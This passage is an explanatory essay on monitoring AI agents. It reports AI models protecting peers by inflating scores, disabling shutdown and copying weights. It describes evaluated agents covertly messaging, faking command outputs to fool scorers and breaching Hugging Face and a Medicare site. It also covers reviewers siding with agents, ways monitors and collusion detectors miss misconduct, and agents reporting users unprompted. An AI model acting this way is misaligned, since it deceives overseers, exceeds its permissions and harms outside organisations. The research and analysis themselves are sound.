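With k = 9 judges, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even a thousand judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. A unanimous verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that such judges share pretraining data, model families and later training, so buying from several suppliers may not make them independent.

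Giving the monitors different evidence may work better than adding more of them. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that a rule requiring approvals based on different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at equal safety. The study used small models to check payments, and a stricter, preregistered worst-case test failed. In the bakery, one monitor could read the wholesaler's invoice and another the record of sacks received, so the second might notice something that the invoice does not show.

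### Judges that protect their peers

Shared mistakes can make a judge lenient even if it has no preference about the outcome. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz looked for something closer to favouritism, which they call peer-preservation. In one of their scenarios, which *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes as part of an independent replication, a "critic" agent scored 20 outputs from another AI agent. The other agent would be shut down if its score fell below a threshold, and the researchers had written the outputs so that an honest score would fall below it. Company files or a memory summary gave the critic a record of its past work with the other agent, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent.

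Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, summarises results for seven models, all of which protected the other agent in at least some runs. Some inflated its score, while others changed its shutdown settings or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in up to 95% of runs when the other agent was a trusted partner. GPT-5.2 inflated scores and interfered with shutdowns at moderate rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical. An operator who sees such a refusal can appoint another judge, but would have no reason to after receiving a false score.

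The replication tested five of these models and found the same general pattern. Critics favoured their peers whatever the relationship, and favoured trusted peers more. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash again with an unchanged set-up, their results also differed from their earlier ones. The replication suggests that the model behind Google's interface may have changed, but could not confirm this. If so, a company that rents a model as a monitor may end up using a different model from the one it tested.

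Some of these measurements come from another AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which extracted the scores from the transcripts and identified refusals. In the replication, 50 of its verdicts were checked by hand. The figures for disabled shutdowns and copied files are more reliable because they come directly from records of what the agents did.

The replication gives a reason to doubt that peer-preservation comes from loyalty among AI systems, as the name suggests. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept everything else the same. In the four models tested, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI. They may have been reluctant to cause serious harm to someone they had worked with. That reluctance is still a fault in a judge, but it would probably matter less when an unfavorable verdict only delays an invoice overnight.

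Dietrich proposes that developers remove model names from whatever a supervising model reads, so that it cannot recognise a peer, but has not yet tested the idea. If critics protect people as readily as AI systems, hiding a model's identity may have little effect. It might be more effective to hide the working relationship or the consequences of a low score, since a monitor needs neither to compare an invoice with a delivery note.

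The effect of the past relationship is a particular problem for trust based on a good record. Perret and colleagues' model assumes that the checks a truster still makes reveal the truth, but the critics in the peer-preservation study gave trusted partners higher scores for work that deserved to fail. If the bakery's purchasing agent has worked with the wholesaler's agent for years, its spot checks might be both rarer and more forgiving. Someone with no history with the wholesaler would be a safer checker.

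Some critics also scored honestly when they believed people were monitoring them and inflated the scores when they did not. Dietrich infers that checking a sample of a model's outputs is not enough oversight, because a model can adapt to a known pattern of checks. However, the researchers told the critics whether anyone was monitoring them. A model that cannot tell which of its verdicts someone will check risks being caught whenever it inflates a score. The result therefore counts against announced or predictable checks, but gives less reason to doubt random ones.

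### What collusion detectors respond to

A monitor of a group may also have to judge whether several agents are secretly working together. Because colluding agents can write messages that look innocent, some researchers use probes, which read a model's internal activations. Researchers had published strong results for two such detectors. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested what detectors of this kind pick up.

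In their main task, a committee of three to eight agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes between two options, one of which the evidence supports. Some agents receive a private instruction to secretly steer the group towards the other. In the earlier tests of both detectors, every colluder and no honest agent had received such an instruction, so a detector could score well just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it.

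They report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The first published detector scored 0.46 when it had to tell colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman's version of the second detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

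They then trained a new probe with refusers among its examples. It scored a perfect 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the private instructions from the text the model read. The refusers' instructions had included an extra sentence saying they had declined, and the probe had apparently relied on it. Removing the instructions also gave the probe a kind of input it had not seen in training, which may explain some of the fall.

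A detector that responds to an instruction to collude can accuse an honest agent that was invited to collude and refused. In Varian's lending groups, that would mean penalising the member who refuses a bribe. The detector can also miss agents that collude without being instructed to, as the DeepSeek sellers did when told only to maximise profit.

Timing can also make a detector look better than it is. A simple rule based only on agents' votes reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Such a rule could help an investigator afterwards, but it could not stop the committee from making the wrong decision.

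Reading the discussion did not reliably expose collusion either. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal before the vote. Even a monitor given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's activations do contain its decision. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join the collusion. A probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 even with the instructions removed. In another test, they trained the secret goal into the agents' weights so that no instruction was necessary. Probes separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, though they acknowledge that this score may partly reflect other traces of the training.

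As a monitor, the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. If ten in every 10,000 committee decisions involved collusion, it would catch four or five and raise about 100 false alarms. It also needs access to the activations of every agent in the group, so a marketplace could not use it on forty suppliers' agents unless each supplier, or the company that runs its model, agreed to share those activations.

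## What monitoring has shown in real deployments

In the tests of monitors, researchers already knew which agents had misbehaved, but outside those tests somebody has to find out. In the best-documented case, OpenAI was evaluating agents in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

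OpenAI was running these agents internally, without the safeguards it uses in its products. It was also running the agent that broke into an Australian government website in June internally and without those safeguards. Both cases involve real agents on real networks, but they provide little evidence about the monitors that customers rely on, such as the reviewer in Codex.

### Warnings before the attack

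In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes several occasions on which its staff or its security software noticed something wrong.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
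| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal software store crashed, staff found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store with tighter access and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

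The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face cut off the intruders and announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. The alert on 19 July came from what the agents were doing to OpenAI's systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face.

According to The Indian Express, METR has listed the ways a monitor that checks each action can fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection. A human reviewer may also wrongly clear it. The June alert resembles this last failure. The software raised an alarm and the staff correctly identified the cause, but they let the evaluation continue. Better detection would have helped only if it had changed that decision. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

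The agents' reasoning seems to have been evidence that never reached a monitor. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding agents and paid less attention to research work of this kind.

Reading the agents' reasoning would probably have helped. Arora's remark that no single agent looked suspicious does not fit the transcripts. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and others openly discussed faking evidence for the scorer. Any of these passages would have been grounds for an alarm, although a monitor would have needed to compare many agents to show how far the problem had spread. The problem would have been harder to detect from actions alone, because in May the agents left their first messages using credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Arora says current monitors tend to miss the use of authorised tools for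 unintended purposes.

### Why the investigators needed AI reviewers

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company, over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

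OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the length of the transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels. At eight hours per novel, one person working full time would need about 40 years to read them.

The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these often directed other agents. The model time was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided it free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, so the investigators could only spot-check that too.

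Some of the errors the investigators found were basic. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Other results depended on how the AI reviewers interpreted the question. One search found that at least 20% of agents had a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had suggested about 50%. The 20% figure measures interest, although The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five agents had tried to tamper with their records. A separate search found 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had successfully faked the output of a command. It missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

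### Reviewers that took the agents' side

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying without questioning it. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

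GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, accounted for about 5% of the agents. Its leniency could therefore come from the kind of similarity between judge and judged that Goel and colleagues measured. It could also come from reading many pages of an agent's own justifications, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier for this reason. The investigators cannot separate these explanations because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. Having another company's model read the same transcripts would help. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face used a different company's model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, to investigate the attack. But Hugging Face presumably worked from its own servers' records and not from the agents' reasoning.

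More seriously, the AI reviewers may have deliberately misled the investigators. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident they would have caught one. They also note that reading about agents that colluded could have made the AI reviewers more likely to think of collusion. Cotra says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the team does not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this.

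These doubts affect some findings more than others. Ordinary software can count messages and a person can read a quoted passage, but judgements about motive are less secure. Wijk and colleagues report that whenever agents reasoned about manipulating their transcripts, they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. That is reassuring, but a charitable AI reviewer would probably report the same thing.

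Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI reviewers' errors, but they say a similar investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI. In practice, they could either have AI read all the transcripts unreliably or have people read a few carefully.

### Whether the records were accurate

Even a monitor that read the transcripts perfectly would have depended on their accuracy. Arora told The Indian Express that a monitor is weak if it reads records that the monitored agent can edit. OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate records of agents' commands, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. However, Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. In one case, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the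 recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

The two accounts may be compatible. The agents replaced the command that ran, so the log accurately recorded a false output without anyone editing it afterwards. A monitor reading that log would still be misled about what the agent had done, unless it noticed the earlier steps that set up the replacement. All the fakes found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

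Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and erased recent history. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and their attacks on OpenAI's systems after 13 July. So no outside investigator has confirmed the late-May sighting in the table or examined how well the company responded to its alerts.

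The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

Critics object that three people with six days and a list of approved questions could not investigate properly. They also argue that an investigation is not independent if the company involved can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the second point. They knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and took no payment apart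 from the free model use. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report says so.

OpenAI widened access when the investigators asked. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described the gaps this left, it added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then substantially revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but an investigation limited to the original two days would have relied on a much narrower selection of transcripts.

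The objection to the narrow scope seems stronger than the objection to the redactions. The investigators could warn readers about a damaging redaction, but they could not study the safeguards at all. METR itself thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and ask whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

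### The Medicare breach

A breach in June went unnoticed for much longer than the Hugging Face attack, which was hard to miss once it had succeeded. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending, and the agent got around the restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

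Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates from government documents. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

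Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the problem, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in the Australian government. A better monitor could have shortened only the first delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and now thinks it is better to give partial information sooner.

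The government's own systems had not detected the June breach either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted it to search its past records.

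Later discoveries took even longer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing a report in The Guardian, says that OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government site in June. The company told the state government after a 48-hour review. It was now reporting breaches much sooner after finding them, but it had taken about three months to find this one.

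### The cost of searching old records

OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes of its records uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reports. The search covers tests as far back as November 2025, and Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* says the company expects it to take months. These figures all come from OpenAI. At $500,000 a day, three months would cost about $45 million.

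Breaches are rare, so false alarms could easily outnumber real cases in such a search. OpenAI has not published the false alarm rate of its search, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is spent ruling out innocent cases.

People searching old records can look for things that nobody thought suspicious at the time, which is an advantage over live monitoring. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. But the search could not prevent any of those incidents, and if an organisation first hears about a breach three months later, others could have exploited the same weakness in the meantime.

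### What developers report about their own monitors

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training runs and evaluations of its leading models. It says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

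Both claims are plausible, given how openly the agents described their plans. But they are OpenAI's own claims, and the outside investigators were not allowed to assess the safeguards. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve its search for this kind of behaviour, so the monitor should do well on that incident but may do worse on the next one. OpenAI also does not say how many false alarms the system raises.

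An alarm a day before the breach would have given less notice than the alarm on 27 June, which came two weeks before and did not stop the evaluation. The more important change may therefore be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. In June they could leave an evaluation running without having to show that it was safe. How long staff will follow the new rule probably depends on how often it interrupts harmless work.

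OpenAI also used its monitors to look for trends in a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. This supports Hall and Thompson's view that monitors are useful for measuring how common misconduct is, provided that developers also measure how serious it is.

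Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents in which its agents had breached Australian government websites. The value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the company has searched. In early July, OpenAI could probably have said the same in good faith, although its agent had entered the Medicare site weeks earlier.

### Incidents missing from the record

These cases became public because monitoring failed. When a monitor works, there is usually no victim and no investigation, so a collection of published incidents makes monitors look worse than they are. In OpenAI's example, the reviewer in Codex denied seven of the 720 requests, but nobody knows how many of those seven would have done any harm.

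It can also make them look better, because it leaves out breaches that nobody has found. More than 100 notified organisations sounds like a lot on its own and very few next to billions of runs, but neither comparison gives the share of bad runs that monitors miss. Calculating that share would require knowing how many bad runs monitors caught at the time and how many everyone missed.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see, and they usually solve it by comparing two separate searches. Suppose a developer's live monitor finds 40 breaches in a year, the affected organisations independently find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor caught half of the breaches the organisations found. If it also caught half of the rest, there were about 80 breaches in total, 30 of them on neither list.

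The method assumes that victims notice the breaches the monitor misses as easily as any others. But the monitor and the victim are both likely to miss a quiet breach. The Medicare breach, for example, would have been on neither list in June. The true total would therefore probably be higher than 80.

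## Privacy, reporting and other civil-liberties concerns

OpenAI's search of its old records covers the company's own tests and training runs. A deployer that searched its customers' records in the same way would learn a lot about them, because an agent that acts for people has to handle their messages, money and plans.

### One appointment, several records

Suppose one of the bakery's employees asks her personal agent to find a psychiatrist who accepts her insurance and has an opening outside her shifts. The agent reads her calendar and insurance documents, searches her email for a doctor her sister once recommended, compares three clinics, books an appointment at one and pays a deposit. These steps could leave several records, depending on how the companies involved monitor agents.

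| Record | What it could contain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal identifier | A marker that an AI agent sent the request | The clinic and the bank |
| Identifier with an agent card | Her name, the goal she set and the agent's tools | The clinic, the bank and perhaps other agents |
| Clinic's log | The agent's requests and the clinic's replies | The clinic and its software supplier |
| Deployer's log | Her shifts, her insurance number, her sister's email and the clinics the agent rejected | The deployer, its monitors and anyone who can legally demand the log |
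| Chain of thought | The agent's guesses about her, such as that she is hiding the visit from her manager | The deployer and any monitor that reads the reasoning |

The minimal identifier reveals almost nothing about the user. From an agent card, the bank could learn why she is paying the clinic, which it would otherwise have to guess. The deployer's log reveals more than a phone call would. A receptionist would learn her name, her insurer and her reason for calling, but the log also records which doctors she decided against. It also contains information about her sister, who never agreed to be included.

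An agent's chain of thought can contain things its user never told anyone, and a later reader may mistake the agent's wrong guesses for facts. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that logging an AI system's thoughts could affect its user's privacy, much as monitoring private conversations or a journal might. A log of the agent's reasoning is one of the most intrusive records but also one of the most useful for safety, since OpenAI found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions alone.

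Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over a wide variety of human activities, information about the agents might be "tantamount to information about the users". They add that an agent may be easier to watch than a person. Someone who wanted to follow an employee's day without access to her agent would have to collect data from her phone, bank, email provider and clinic. If she uses an agent, most of that data passes through one deployer. A government could therefore pressure a single company for the records, or the company could misuse them.

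Until recently, a government that collected everything would have struggled to read it. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that when Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass collection of data, the agency could point to little more than one case the programme had helped it catch, an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that language models have removed this limit. His main example, a federal operation against protesters, is hypothetical, but he says all the technology for it is already in widespread use.

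Designers can avoid some of this exposure, but doing so can weaken oversight. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report on a workshop about AI agents, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) write that many mechanisms for making agents visible may conflict with designs that prioritize privacy and security. An agent that ran entirely on the employee's own phone would keep her search for a psychiatrist from the deployer, but the deployer could not then stop the agent from doing something dangerous.

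### Intrusion and self-censorship

Intrusion is the harm a person suffers when someone sees what they meant to keep private, even if nothing else follows. The evidence that monitoring AI agents can intrude on people is fairly direct, because it comes from what the records contain. It is less obvious how much a monitor adds to the intrusion, since the deployer's computers already process the same information. A monitor makes the intrusion worse mainly when it creates a lasting record or gives a new reader access.

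An automatic check that discards what it reads exposes employees much less than a file that staff can open. Some cloud providers offer business customers this kind of check, although Chan and colleagues note that Google's "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours. The protection weakens once the check raises an alarm, because a person may then read the material to see whether the alarm is real. If misconduct is rare, most people whose material is read this way will be innocent.

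People who expect a monitor to read their requests may stop making some of them, so an employee might never ask about psychiatrists. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which records what they say. He says people under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves, and he expects AI to make this worse by letting companies and governments understand conversations in bulk. The concern about monitored requests is an extrapolation from his claims about the surveillance of people, for which he gives no measurements.

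There is some reason to doubt that monitoring has had a large chilling effect so far. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* observes that many users share deeply personal thoughts with chatbots, even though companies such as OpenAI scan conversations for signs of danger. But some of those users may not know about the scanning, and the conversations that others avoid can't be counted. A deployer could test for the effect by telling a random half of its users that a monitor reads their agents' work, then comparing how often each half asks about health, law or politics. Unfortunately, the test would itself require sorting private requests by topic.

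### Records with a second use

A deployer that collects records for safety may later want to use them for something else. Schneier gives the example of Google, which once planned to choose advertisements by the content of people's Gmail messages and later stopped. He guesses that Google stopped because keywords alone revealed too little to be useful to advertisers, and he thinks AI will make such data valuable again.

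AI also makes it possible to search old conversations for people nobody suspected at the time. Schneier imagines a government asking for everyone planning to attend a political protest. A government could afford a search on that scale, though most snoopers could not. OpenAI's review of its agents' past runs uses the same technique for a good purpose.

Records reveal more when combined. Ball describes how an agency could buy commercial data that links an anonymous social media account to a name, because the owner once used the account to log in to a delivery service. An agent that logs in to dozens of services for its user would create many such links. None of these examples involves misuse of an agent's log, so the danger to agents' users is again an extrapolation, though a small one.

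Old records can protect people too. If the agent pays the wrong clinic, the log may be the employee's only proof of what happened. OpenAI would not have found the Medicare breach if it had deleted its records immediately. These benefits justify keeping some records, but they do not require letting anyone search them for any purpose.

### When an alarm reaches the police

When bad actions are rare, most alarms are false, so a deployer that acts on them may penalise innocent people. Human review helps but may not be enough. If a monitor wrongly flagged 4,000 users as planning violence and reviewers cleared 95% of them, the deployer would still report 200 innocent people to the police.

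The harm an error causes depends heavily on the penalty. An innocent user can confirm a paused payment in a minute but cannot undo a visit from armed police.

The best-documented case concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to Financial Express, which cites The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees examined the messages, and some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured at least 25.

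OpenAI has since changed its criteria. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the new criteria better account for users who do not discuss the target, means or timing of an attack. It also reports that OpenAI says it would now refer the same messages to the police. The company also discovered that the user had opened a second account after the ban. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has also refused to give the government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

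The monitor worked in this case, and the disputed decision came afterwards, as it did when OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue. But a rule under which OpenAI would have referred this user to the police might also lead it to refer many people who write about violence and never commit any. To judge the new criteria, we would need to know how many people OpenAI refers under them and how many of those turn out to be dangerous.

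Canadian ministers have threatened a law that would require reports. Michael Geist, a specialist in internet law at the University of Ottawa, said in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on emails, and that he sees no significant difference between that and doing the same with chatbots. Agents may add a reason for caution, because a monitor could mistake an agent's research for its user's state of mind. For example, the employee's agent might open a clinic's page on suicide while comparing psychiatrists.

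### Agents that report on their own initiative

People made the decision about Tumbler Ridge, but an agent with access to email could decide on its own to report someone. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces WhistleBench, a collection of test cases for measuring how likely different models are to do this. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt as a case where the agent, without the user's approval or knowledge, emails an official, a journalist or an internal authority, or saves incriminating correspondence somewhere it is not supposed to.

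*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) also examined how prompts, task complexity and available tools affect disclosure. To the extent that these factors matter, deployers partly decide whether an agent will inform on its users, because they control much of its setup.

The definition of an attempt covers both a note to a company's own compliance office and a message to a newspaper, although the second would do far more damage if the agent were wrong. Willingness to report is also different from accuracy. Companies would not want to use an agent that reported every honest bookkeeping mistake along with every fraud, yet it would have a very high rate of whistleblowing.

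Slavkovik and colleagues argue that agents should be able to blow the whistle in some circumstances. They point out that an agent serves both its user and its developer, and that the developer knows much more about the agent than the user does. An agent that reported on its developer could reduce this imbalance. Earlier studies found that websites collected visitors' data without consent, even where the law clearly forbade it. The software that records visitors' choices could, for example, alert its developer when this happens. If nothing changed, it could then tell an auditor, and eventually the users and regulators.

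Slavkovik and colleagues are much more cautious about agents that report on their users. They treat this as a question of when to break confidentiality, as a doctor sometimes must. In one of their examples, a smart speaker picks up a conversation between people planning a terrorist attack. In another, a smart house detects marijuana in a teenager's bedroom and calls the police. They think the agent's duty is unclear even in the first case, and they favour very strong privacy protection in the home.

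To prevent what they call "random snitching", they propose that an institution treat a report on a producer as protected whistleblowing only if it meets several conditions:

- the report breaks a duty of secrecy but goes through an authorised channel;
- the agent had privileged access to the information;
- the report alleges serious wrongdoing by the producer;
- the claim is coherent and no reliable evidence contradicts it;
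- the report goes first to the producer's compliance staff, unless it is urgent enough to go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator.

The institution would then replace the agent's identity with a pseudonym, restrict access to the evidence and open an investigation. If the compliance staff failed to act, the report would move up to the auditor or the regulator. An agent that emailed a newspaper would be making an unauthorised disclosure, which the institution would penalise.

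A reporting channel that tests the evidence is much safer than letting agents write to whomever they like, but the test is weak. A claim passes if nothing reliable contradicts it, so an attacker could trigger an investigation of an innocent company by planting a forged invoice where an agent would find it. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might also use the channel to extract confidential information. They expect producers to resist paying for a system that could expose them.

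If a widely used model mistook a normal accounting practice for fraud, its copies could accuse thousands of businesses in the same week, whereas an accountant who made the same mistake would accuse only one employer. Slavkovik and colleagues say the law still has to settle who is liable for a wrongful report. They also ask whether the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, which protects people who report breaches of EU law, covers an engineer who builds an agent to do the reporting.

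A milder alternative is for the agent to tell its own user. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* tests whether an assistant does this when it finds a hidden message. The bakery's purchasing agent could tell the owner that the wholesaler seems to have billed twice, and the owner could count the sacks before accusing anyone. Telling the user works well when the user is the victim, but not when the user is the wrongdoer.

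### What American law allows

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains how it might apply to a law that required AI companies to monitor their users. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), government surveillance counts as a search if it violates a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Under *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), people generally have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank. On that basis, the Constitution might not protect conversations with an AI system.

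Later decisions have weakened this rule for digital records. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court gave emails held by a provider more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to mobile phone location records. De Mello Barreto takes three factors from *Carpenter*: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether their collection is inescapable and automatic. He thinks the first two favour privacy for AI conversations, but the third supports it less because people still choose to type each question.

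That weakness is smaller for agents. The employee chose to ask for an appointment, but she didn't choose to disclose each email the agent opened while arranging it. An agent that worked for her every night would generate records as automatically as a phone does. A court could also reasonably treat two records of her one appointment differently, although the deployer's log would contain both. The deposit is a bank record, as in *Miller*, while the agent's message to the clinic resembles the emails in *Warshak*.

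A separate statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, limits companies' access to their users' communications, but its exceptions leave them considerable freedom. A company can monitor with consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect its own rights and property. It can also tell the police if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, though De Mello Barreto notes that AI companies have no clear obligation to report such danger.

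Courts have upheld reporting duties in other industries. Online services, for example, must report any child sexual abuse material they detect, but they do not have to look for it. Appeals courts have accepted this law because, as one put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A similar California bill would have given AI developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, but the governor vetoed it.

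If companies have to report only what they find, they have a reason not to look. De Mello Barreto suggests that AI companies might move their models onto users' devices or develop encryption that lets a model work on data nobody else can read.

Banks have a heavier duty under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires them to keep records of customers and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records and because the duty applied to specific kinds of transaction. The Act is a good model for an agent that moves money. It fits a personal assistant's log less well, since a list of payments reveals much less than the reasoning behind them, and de Mello Barreto thinks blanket monitoring of AI conversations could be unconstitutional.

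### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as most public bodies, so it applies to monitoring by deployers. It covers any information about an identifiable living person. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's log may therefore be personal data, for example when the agent has access to files that identify people. The regulation protects anyone identifiable in the log, such as an employee's relatives, as well as the employee.

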